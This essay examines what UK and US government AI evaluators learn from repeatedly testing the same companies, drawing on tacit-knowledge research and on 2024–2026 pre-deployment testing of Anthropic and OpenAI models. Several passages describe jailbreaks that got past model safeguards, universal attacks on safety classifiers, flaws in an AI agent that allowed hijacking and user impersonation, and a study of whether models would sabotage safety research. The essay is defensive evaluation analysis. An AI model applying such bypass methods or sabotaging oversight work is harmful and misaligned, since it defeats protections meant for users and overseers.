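# What Government AI Evaluators Learn from Testing One Company Repeatedly

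## Tacit knowledge and how far it travels

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack or make weapons, and for weaknesses in the safeguards companies build around them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI; until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute) have each tested some companies' models many times, often before public release. The public sees at most a report with some scores and a description of the method.

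Evaluators who test the same company repeatedly also learn things that never appear in a report. They learn which of the company's settings distort a score, what an odd result usually means, and whom to call about it. If this knowledge is important, a government loses something whenever experienced testers resign or a company withdraws access, and its first test of an unfamiliar company will be worse than its fifth test of a familiar one. Working closely with a company might also make an evaluator more lenient with it. Few outsiders have studied AI evaluators, and most of the public evidence comes from the institutes and the companies themselves. Bank examiners, drug and device regulators, and military testers have much longer records. Sociologists and economists have spent decades studying how know-how moves from one workplace to another.

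### What tacit knowledge is

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not written down, and in some cases cannot. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In the stock example, which Polanyi had already used in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), a cyclist can truthfully claim to know how to ride a bicycle but be unable to explain how they keep their balance.

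The opposite of tacit knowledge is codified knowledge, which someone has put into a form that others can use without meeting its author, such as a manual, a test suite or a database. Some tacit knowledge can become codified. Polanyi's cyclist cannot put the skill into words, but much of what people call tacit knowledge in offices and laboratories is unwritten only because nobody has got round to recording it or realised that it was worth recording.

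The British sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. In AI testing, an example might be that a company's test server stops any task after ten minutes. Every engineer there knows this and would mention it if asked, but it isn't in any manual.

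Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. AI testing involves little physical skill. The closest example is perhaps the practised eye of someone who has read thousands of transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did. That person may stop at an odd line while scrolling and only afterwards work out what is wrong with it.

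Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a trade, and people acquire it by living or working among those who have it. Examples include the rules for using a language and a tester's judgement of whether a model that passed a task by an unexpected route cheated or found a clever solution. What counts as cheating depends on what people in the field currently accept, which changes, so new staff mostly learn it by arguing over cases with colleagues.

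In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins calls relational knowledge the key to distinguishing the three kinds. An institute can recover relational knowledge from a departing tester through a long exit interview or better notes. Notes will be much less help in passing on a practised eye or a sense of what counts as cheating, which a successor has to build up by reading transcripts with experienced testers.

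### What a tester knows

A second way of dividing the same knowledge is by where it is useful. The following case is invented.

A tester at a government institute gives a new model 100 hacking exercises, and the model solves 22. The same company's previous model solved 61, and the new one is better at nearly everything else, so the tester doubts the score and opens the transcripts. Dozens of runs stop in the middle of a command, all at about the same length, which suggests that something in the test setup is cutting the model off. The tester remembers that this company's interface for outside testers counts the model's hidden reasoning towards the limit on answer length. Questions officially go to a shared mailbox, where a reply takes three days, so the tester instead messages an engineer who fixed a similar fault in the spring. The engineer replies within the hour that a colleague lowered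 the default limit last week. With the old limit restored, the model solves 67. The published report gives that score and, in an appendix, the limit.

Evaluators learn general skills that would help at any company, including doubting a score that is out of line, reading the transcripts before believing it, and recognising runs that were cut short. Knowing about the quirk in the interface is nearly useless at other companies, except as a reminder to ask how the next one counts.

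Knowing which engineer to message is also firm-specific, strictly speaking, but it is different enough to treat separately, as knowledge of people. A staff directory would give an evaluator the engineer's name, but the engineer answers quickly because the two have dealt with each other before. That advantage can disappear in a day if the engineer changes jobs. But if the engineer moves to a rival company that the institute also tests, the relationship becomes useful there, unlike knowledge of the quirk in the interface.

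The tester could then write a small program that flags every run ending at the limit. That would make part of the skill available to a newcomer on the first day. So the amount of tacit knowledge at an institute depends partly on how diligently its staff write things down, and a well-run institute may have less of it to lose.

The example also makes experience look more reliable than it is. A tester who has traced ten low scores to faulty setups may blame the setup for the eleventh too, even though the model really is weak. Testers who know a company well often guess correctly what went wrong, but they may trust a guess and stop investigating too early.

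### Copying a laser

The classic field study of tacit knowledge, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), concerns a machine that people could not build from its description. It followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968, and the work stayed secret until 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Because a laser either works or does not, Collins could tell whether a laboratory had acquired usable knowledge.

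Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved a person going to work or study elsewhere for a while. A single visit was often not enough. People went home, built a laser that didn't work, and then telephoned or visited again. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had, which suggests that general skill helped too.

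Some of the difficulty arose because scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist admitted to giving visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Those who held back usually answered every question but volunteered nothing. This made them seem open while revealing little to visitors who didn't yet know what to ask. An evaluator on a first visit to an AI company would have the same problem.

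A stranger obstacle was that the builders did not know which parts of their own practice mattered. Collins gives an example in an interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The circuit diagram was accurate but did not show where the parts went, so someone working from it would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Someone who had been to another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

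The opposite mistake also happened when one source laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

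Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. That is discouraging for an institute that hopes to replace an experienced tester with a thorough briefing from the tester's manager.

Collins offered his few laser-builders as an illustration, and conceded that their field was probably unusually suitable for his argument because it was new and experimental. Written instructions also got better. A later article on the more complicated version of the laser included scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. AI testing is easier to pass on than laser-building because much of the apparatus is software. A tester can give a successor the exact program that ran, including details that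 a written description might omit. But the successor cannot copy the part of the setup that sits inside the company and changes without notice.

Rivalry also limited the spread of tacit knowledge. The other British laboratories hardly helped one another, mainly, Collins thought, because they saw themselves as competitors. Even when he told them who else was working on the laser, they made no new contacts. Within Britain, help came from a government defence laboratory, which was far ahead of the rest and had little to fear from them. An institute that tests several rival AI companies is in a similar position to pass knowledge between them, but it may have no right to repeat at one company what it learned in confidence at another.

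### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Collins studied whether know-how passes from one person to another. A separate question is whether skilled people stay as good when they change workplaces. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons, many of whom operate at more than one hospital within a short period. Researchers can therefore compare the same surgeon in different hospitals at nearly the same time, so differences in talent between surgeons need not distort the result. The study measured quality by patient deaths.

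Huckman and Pisano found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done at other hospitals. They also had preliminary evidence that this was because surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's assets, which could include anything from its equipment to its staff.

If the same were true of evaluators, ten rounds of testing at one company would do little for the first round at the next. But Huckman and Pisano conclude only that performance is not *fully* portable, and there may still be an effect too small to detect. More important, every surgeon in the data had already finished a long training and took its benefits to every hospital, so the study measures only what further operations add. AI evaluation is a young field without comparable training, so testers may get much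 of the equivalent of a surgeon's training at their first company. That would make their early experience more portable than the surgeons' experience was, while their later experience might be about as portable.

The evidence on the role of colleagues is better. In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) used records from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, to measure how much doctors who performed two heart procedures had previously worked with the doctors who cared for their patients in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much cases vary) in this shared experience was associated with a 10 to 14 percent reduction in deaths within 30 days. These doctors had the same goal, while an evaluator and a company's engineers share goals only in part. Still, the size of the effect suggests that knowing the people involved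 can matter a good deal even in work as technical as heart procedures.

### Shipyards and forgetting

An evaluator's knowledge might also fade. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) examined this in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, using production data from the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Economists had long known that yards got faster as they built more ships, and had measured a yard's experience by its total output to date. Under that measure, a ship finished two years ago counts as much toward the yard's current knowledge as one finished last month.

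The alternative is to let old experience shrink:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

E(t) is the yard's stock of experience in month t, q(t) is the experience it gains from that month's production, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the stock equals total output to date. A yard that stopped building would still have 78 percent of its experience after a year if λ were 0.98, but only about 3 percent if λ were 0.75.

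Argote and colleagues found that knowledge from production faded rapidly, and that measuring it by total output greatly overstated how much lasted. Shipyards that began production later started out more productive than the early ones had, so something had reached them from outside. But once a yard was in production, it did not appear to gain from what other yards were learning.

The finding on forgetting has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building. A yard slows down when it switches to an unfamiliar design, and in cruder data that can look like forgetting. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The shipyards are therefore weak evidence that an institute's knowledge is lost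 within months.

Data on whole firms cannot isolate the effect of people leaving, because the analyst has to count the experience of someone who left last year as if that person were still at work, as David and Brachet (2011) note in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*. They had records of individual paramedics from every ambulance run for an injured patient in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They could therefore separate the experience an ambulance company loses when the paramedics who stay get rusty from the experience it loses when others leave and newcomers replace them. Companies lost experience in both ways, and turnover had twice the effect of rustiness.

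Organizational memory is what an agency still knows after the people who learned it have left, and the Mississippi result suggests that ambulance companies had rather little. AI institutes could retain more or less than that. David and Brachet argue that poor records worsen the losses from both departures and forgetting, because newcomers have nothing to consult and veterans have nothing to refresh their memories with. They also argue that rapid technical change makes departures less harmful, since the veterans' experience was already going out of date. AI models change very fast, so some of what a tester learned from a model two years ago would be useless today even if the tester had stayed.

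### Four signs of tacit knowledge

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, and asking people about it works badly. Evaluators who value their own experience will tend to rate their tacit knowledge highly, and Collins warned that people often cannot name the sources of what they know. It is better to look for the effects of tacit knowledge. Four effects would count as signs of it, though each can have other causes.

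1. Findings improve over successive rounds while access stays equal. The condition about access matters, because an evaluator who gets more of it in each round would probably find more anyway. Iterative testing, in which the developer changes the system after each round and the same evaluators test it again, also pushes the other way. The easy faults disappear first, so a team that merely keeps up its rate of discovery may be getting better.

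2. Newcomers who have all the documents do worse than old hands. The laser-builders are the clearest case. The fair comparison is with newcomers of equal general skill, since otherwise the gap may only show that the agency hired beginners.

3. Performance drops when experienced staff leave, as it did in the Mississippi ambulance companies. A budget cut can cause departures and bad work at the same time, so the timing needs a close look.

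4. Teams with experience at one company start better at a new company than teams without it. Only this sign bears on transfer, because the other three would appear even if everything an evaluator learned were specific to one firm. If the team has brought its software along, however, codified knowledge may be doing the work.

None of the four would show how much independence an evaluator lost in gaining the knowledge, and the laser study gives a reason to expect some loss. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that it preferred to give information to people who had something to give back. Six of the twelve transfers grew out of earlier exchanges, and five more involved some direct or indirect acquaintance. One of those five came about because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone in a different department of the source laboratory. The remaining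 transfer began with an unsolicited letter, and the link was fragile at first. If know-how at AI companies moves in the same way, an evaluator gets it by being on good terms with the staff and having something to offer them, even if that is only discretion.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. It can happen without bribes or the promise of a job. A tester who depends on an engineer's quick replies may hesitate over an awkward finding or gradually come to see the product as its makers do, even if nobody intends this. An evaluator with no power to forbid anything is not a regulator in the full sense, but it can still soften the wording of a result or choose not to pursue a question.

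The same three questions therefore apply to every evaluator, whether it tests AI models, banks, drugs or weapons. Does it build up knowledge through repeated contact with one company? Does any of that knowledge transfer to another company? Does the repeated contact make it less independent?

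## Repeated testing of Anthropic and OpenAI by the UK and US institutes, 2024 to 2025

Most of what outsiders know about repeated government testing of AI concerns the American companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly ran one short test of a new model from each company before its release. By the summer of 2025 the institutes' staff were attacking the companies' safeguards, telling the engineers what had worked, and then attacking the repaired versions. They were in touch with the engineers about once a week, and at times daily. If testers build up tacit knowledge of a company, there should be evidence of it in this work.

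### Two short tests in 2024

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to its own list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gained its own access in August 2024 by signing separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. From the start, it also planned to advise them, together with UK AISI, on possible safety improvements.

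The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, staff had access to the model for a limited period. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Anthropic received the findings before the release.

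According to the full technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testers first ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything in the setup that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the instructions and the test environment, ran the full set, and corrected a few remaining bugs. The report describes these repairs only in general terms, so a newcomer could not learn from it which faults Claude's setup tends to produce.

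The testers had also tuned their software more to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to the comparison models from OpenAI. This made them less likely to underestimate the new Claude, but the institutes warned that it could also create arbitrary differences between models. Familiarity with one company's products can therefore distort comparisons with another's, even when the testers don't intend to favour either.

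The safeguards test gives the best evidence that something carried over from earlier work. UK AISI had previously written a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a public set of harmful questions, the old model complied 98.7 percent of the time at the first attempt. When UK AISI tried the unaltered jailbreak on the upgraded model, it complied 77.8 percent of the time at the first attempt and 97.8 percent within five attempts. Other attacks carried over less predictably. One got the old model to comply 25 percent of the time and the new one 36 percent, while the success rate of another, over 20 attempts, fell from 53 percent to 19 percent. Experience with one version was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to the next. The jailbreak that carried over so well was also codified knowledge, since the US institute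 used it in its own tests without having written it.

In December the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. Unlike the first, it did not cover the model's safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the US institute with its hacking and biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The early version of o1 that the testers received kept making mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Problems remained after a full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They cautioned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

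The institutes quickly reused some methods from testing one company when they tested the other. For its test of Claude, the US institute piloted a way of giving a model bioinformatics software while it answered biology questions, and it used the same method with o1 a month later. UK AISI gave both models the same 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. All this knowledge consisted of software and test questions, which are easy to reuse.

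NIST's summary of the o1 tests gives the model a score of 36 percent on hacking tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", but the full technical report gives 46 percent. Both give 46 percent for the best comparison model, so o1 appears well behind it in the summary and level with it in the full report.

Published tests of this kind were rare. A later profile of UK AISI by the business magazine Raconteur listed performance tests of only these two models. The institute has tested others but says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

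### Continuing work on safeguards in 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of a year's work with the two institutes. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* followed a day later, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) on 25 September. Both government statements are a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies for details, so the fullest public descriptions of the testing come from the companies themselves.

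Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and became continuous. The work focused mainly on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system designed to detect and stop jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. Anthropic sent the institutes newer versions as it improved the system.

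Anthropic also supplied the models in several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, helped them judge how harmful an answer was. Anthropic gave the testers documents on the design of the safeguards and the weaknesses it already knew about, as well as the detailed rules on what Claude may not discuss.

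They could also see the classifiers' scores directly, which showed whether a change had helped even when the attempt failed. Without the scores, they would have had to guess what to change next. The two sides had daily communication channels and frequent technical discussions during critical phases.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to test its safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. UK AISI received unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance, and it could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that testers could examine the others separately, and it built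 special configurations in response to UK AISI's earlier findings. The teams met about once a week.

CAISI, as the US institute was by then called, instead looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to become familiar with the system and later attacked the released product.

### What the testers found

The companies published the results unevenly. Anthropic described five kinds of weakness without saying how many individual flaws the testers found, and neither company published severity ratings.

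| Work | Number of findings | Indications of severity | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, tested by both institutes | Not given; five kinds of weakness | Several "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests | Anthropic fixed individual flaws, improved detection and restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak |
| ChatGPT Agent, tested by CAISI | Two flaws | An attacker could have controlled the computer in the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites; the full attack worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |
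| OpenAI's biological safeguards, tested by UK AISI | More than a dozen reports | Several universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system | OpenAI changed the product and its enforcement of the rules, and gave its classifiers more training |

The findings have no ratings, so the developer's response is perhaps the best indication of how serious each one was. After one jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because it decided that the whole class of weakness needed a new design. That is more work than blocking a single jailbreak. OpenAI fixed the fault in CAISI's report within a day, which shows that it took the report seriously but may also mean that the fault was simple to correct.

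CAISI staff first thought that OpenAI's other security measures made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They discovered their mistake only after further analysis, which combined knowledge of ordinary software security with knowledge of how AI agents fail. A team with only a few days to test the whole product might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the months. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. No before-and-after figures accompany this judgement. Having the same testers measure the improvement is also a problem, because OpenAI used a set of jailbreaks found by UK AISI both to improve its monitoring and to measure its progress. The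 defences may therefore be strongest against the kinds of attack UK AISI tends to find, and a different team might still find an easy way through.

Both sides have reasons to praise the arrangement. The companies want customers and governments to trust their products. In a policy proposal, OpenAI has also called for a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads testing of the most advanced systems and a strengthened CAISI plays a central part. That proposal is more persuasive if CAISI looks competent. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the US government, according to NIST (2025), and has instructions to help American developers protect themselves. UK AISI says it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers with security. It also depends on access that companies can refuse. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI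 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

The accounts may still be true, and Anthropic's includes the unflattering admission that a jailbreak forced it to redesign its safeguards. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and they had already fixed most of the problems they described. OpenAI correctly notes that real attackers would not have had UK AISI's access, a point that also reassures customers.

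### The claim of "deep system expertise"

Anthropic argues that single evaluations are useful, but that sustained collaboration lets outside teams "develop deep system expertise" and find more complex weaknesses. OpenAI also says that ongoing work can go deeper than one-off tests. Of the findings Anthropic describes, the universal jailbreaks that testers tailored to its defences best support its claim, because they would be hard to build without understanding how those defences work.

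Anthropic, however, had given the testers design documents for the defences and a record of known weaknesses, so they could start from what its staff had already learned. They could also talk to people who had built the defences, just as Collins's laser-builders could talk to people who had built a laser. It is therefore impossible to tell how much they learned by doing the work and how much Anthropic explained to them.

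Wider access is the most obvious rival explanation for the better results of 2025. Testers could switch off protections and watch scores, and a competent team that had never tested the companies before would surely have found more with this access than without it. In its statement, UK AISI credits in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and does not mention growing familiarity. OpenAI notes that its special arrangements made the testing more efficient and exposed failures that would be much harder for malicious users to reach.

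Access and experience are hard to separate, though, because experience may lead to access. Anthropic says that it gave its documents to "trusted" government testers, and OpenAI could not have designed configurations around UK AISI's results until UK AISI had produced some. A new team might have had to work for months before it received the same help. In that case, repeated contact improved the testing by building trust between the two organizations, rather than by giving the testers skills they could use elsewhere.

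More testing time would also have helped. Both technical reports from 2024 say that the institutes could have drawn firmer conclusions from a longer period of testing. In October 2024, UK AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests take a few days, its standard tests one to two weeks and its most intensive tests several weeks. The work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted more than three months. CAISI's reassessment of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent seems a clear case of extra time helping. But evaluators also gain expertise by spending time on a system, so this explanation is an alternative to Anthropic's only to the extent that they used the extra weeks to search more, not to search better.

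The number of flaws that testers find at a company also depends heavily on how good its safeguards are. Any capable tester would find faults in a prototype, and Anthropic mentions weaknesses in its early classifiers. In 2024, attacks that were simple or already public worked against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI found in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that protection still varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to a summary by the trade association techUK. Immature safeguards do not easily explain why UK AISI still found ways through OpenAI's defences after months of repairs, but a team whose skill had stayed the same could also have done this by working harder on each attack.

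The testers' tools also improved. Anthropic says they built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, one of which turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself. A new team can use such a tool at another company without the months of practice its builders may have needed.

The claim is plausible, but the public evidence would look much the same if the testers had gained little tacit knowledge of either company. Access and time probably account for most of the improvement, since UK AISI and OpenAI both credit access, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that extra time can help. Familiarity may account for some of the rest.

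The public record shows none of the four signs of tacit knowledge. Findings became more sophisticated over successive rounds, but access never stayed equal. Neither company describes a newcomer who did worse than experienced testers with the same documents, or a drop in the quality of testing after someone left. As for transfer, UK AISI's staff had worked on Anthropic's safeguards before they began on OpenAI's in May 2025, and OpenAI praises the expertise they brought, but nobody gave the same task to a team without that background. UK AISI had also tested OpenAI's o1 the year before, so the company was not new to it.

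An institute could test for tacit knowledge at fairly low cost by giving a company's new prototype to two teams with the same access, documents, tools and number of days. One team would have tested the earlier versions, and the other would be equally skilled in general but new to the company. If the experienced team found more serious flaws, that would be good evidence of tacit knowledge. Repeating the comparison at a company new to both teams would show whether any of the advantage carries over.

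### Recording what testers learn

The institutes have put a good deal of effort into writing down what their staff know. UK AISI had run several pre-deployment tests by October 2024, when it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. One of UK AISI's methods is a form of preregistration. Staff design the tests and draft the report before they receive the model, so that they can spend a short testing period running tests. The draft covers the background, the tasks, the scoring and the kinds of claims the results might support.

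Staff do not preregister the final prompts and settings, because they can work these out only once they have the model. At this stage, the testers of o1 had to work around its faulty use of tools, and knowing the company's habits would help most. UK AISI also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people at the company who know the model best, so it evidently does not expect documents to be enough.

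The same lessons describe how UK AISI limits information sharing. It divides its staff into groups with different access, gives information only to those who need it, and uses a code name for each main AI company. These precautions protect commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge, but they may also prevent a tester who has solved a problem at one company from telling a colleague with the same problem at another. UK AISI also wants to keep some information from the companies, including its full testing methods. That must get harder when an institute sends a company its attacks every week and then discusses them with the engineers.

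By July 2025 UK AISI was trying to standardize elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, making insights hard to accumulate. If so, evaluators must partly rebuild even their general skills for each new model. The institute responded with a common format for results and a checklist that includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot and fixing gross failures. Researchers also record the methods that failed so that colleagues do not waste time on them. For the more intuitive parts of the craft, UK AISI relies on norms that its staff develop together, and it has set up a working group to coordinate them.

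Software preserves more of what testers know than a checklist can. UK AISI publicly released its testing toolkit, Inspect, in spring 2024, and added a guide to the systems around it in June 2026. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* introduces the guide, which covers tasks such as running untrusted code safely and tracking requests to the companies' models. UK AISI says that teams rarely document this work and that each new team has to develop it from scratch. By that month, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection held over 200 ready-made tests. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organizations that test AI models, both build on Inspect. Apollo gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Other governments have also adopted Inspect.

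Some of UK AISI's newer tools help with reading transcripts, a skill that evaluators develop through practice. Inspect Scout helps them analyse transcripts, and Transect, which the institute introduced in autumn 2026, points them to the parts of an agent's work that deserve a closer look. If these tools work well, newcomers will need less practice.

Evaluators can reuse a codified method at another company, but they may not get the same access there. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used one method to test whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. A tester with the same software and skills could therefore check an odd result more thoroughly at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

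### Teams and turnover

UK AISI seems to organize its technical work by subject rather than by company. It labels its posts with team names such as Red Team, Chem-Bio and Human Influence, and for its work with OpenAI it combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. Blog labels are weak evidence of who works with whom, and smaller groups may well handle a particular company. But if the same red team attacks both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, its members can carry general skills from one to the other without a formal handover. They may have less chance to learn one company's peculiarities than staff who tested only that company, and they are less likely to adopt its outlook.

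UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and later reported more than 100. Even if nobody left in between, most of the later team had joined after May 2024 and had to learn from colleagues, from documents or on the job. The institute's leaders include people who previously ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from industry quickly brings in knowledge of specific companies, but it also brings in old loyalties and friendships.

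Governments struggle to keep such people. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, points to public-sector pay and rigid promotion structures. Slow and restrictive security clearance can also prevent experts who have not lived long in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. But Wallich says that the institute's mission attracts strong specialists, and that the institute has hired some of them more quickly than usual.

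The UK institute's leadership has changed too. In December 2025 its director wrote of having joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont, *Our 2025 year in review*, 2025). Jade Leung, who had become chief technology officer by May 2024, was named vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The American institute has faced more difficulty. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and called the AI institute "effectively done for". The plan targeted probationary staff, who could make up a large share of a new institute. An article in Lawfare argued that by dismissing NIST's probationary staff, the government would lose people who had helped build America's lead in AI. The institute survived, and that summer its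 experts found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so either enough of them had stayed or the institute had replaced those who left.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post. It was the second change of leadership in three months, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and NIST's director took over temporarily. Directors do not usually run the tests, so their departures may do little harm to technical know-how, but they may do more harm to relations with the companies if access depends on trust between senior people.

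It would be more useful to know how long the testers themselves stay, but neither institute gives figures in its public accounts. CAISI also takes on guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and guests can be expected to leave. When they do, their colleagues will still have the test software and the record of what failed, but may have to get to know the company's engineers themselves.

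## More companies and lost access in 2026

In 2026 the institutes signed agreements with more companies, and UK AISI then lost early access to new models from a company it knew well. Both events are unplanned tests of the value of what evaluators have learned. If their know-how applies at other companies, they should start well at a new one. If much of it is specific to one company, part of it should become useless when that company stops sharing its models.

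### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would test the companies' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, so its staff had experience that the published reports didn't cover.

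Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government may take part, so some of what they learn would remain in government even if many CAISI staff resigned. But lessons from classified tests may be hard to share with colleagues who lack clearance.

CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the new terms reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say what had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI's access to its two oldest partners grew or shrank.

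UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day. According to the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the two will develop methods for testing dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. They will also study how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that good testing requires sustained collaboration and depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft was praising organizations that were about to test its products. The expertise it meant is probably mainly what governments know about weapons and hostile hackers, which the institutes did not learn from Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft and CAISI plan to write shared frameworks, datasets and workflows,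 which are codified knowledge that CAISI could reuse elsewhere.

The institutes had already worked with some of these companies. UK AISI expanded an existing partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and the company had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft is a better test of whether the institutes' experience transfers to a new company, but neither institute has published results showing whether its first months there went better than its first months at Anthropic.

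### Cyber tests on several companies' models

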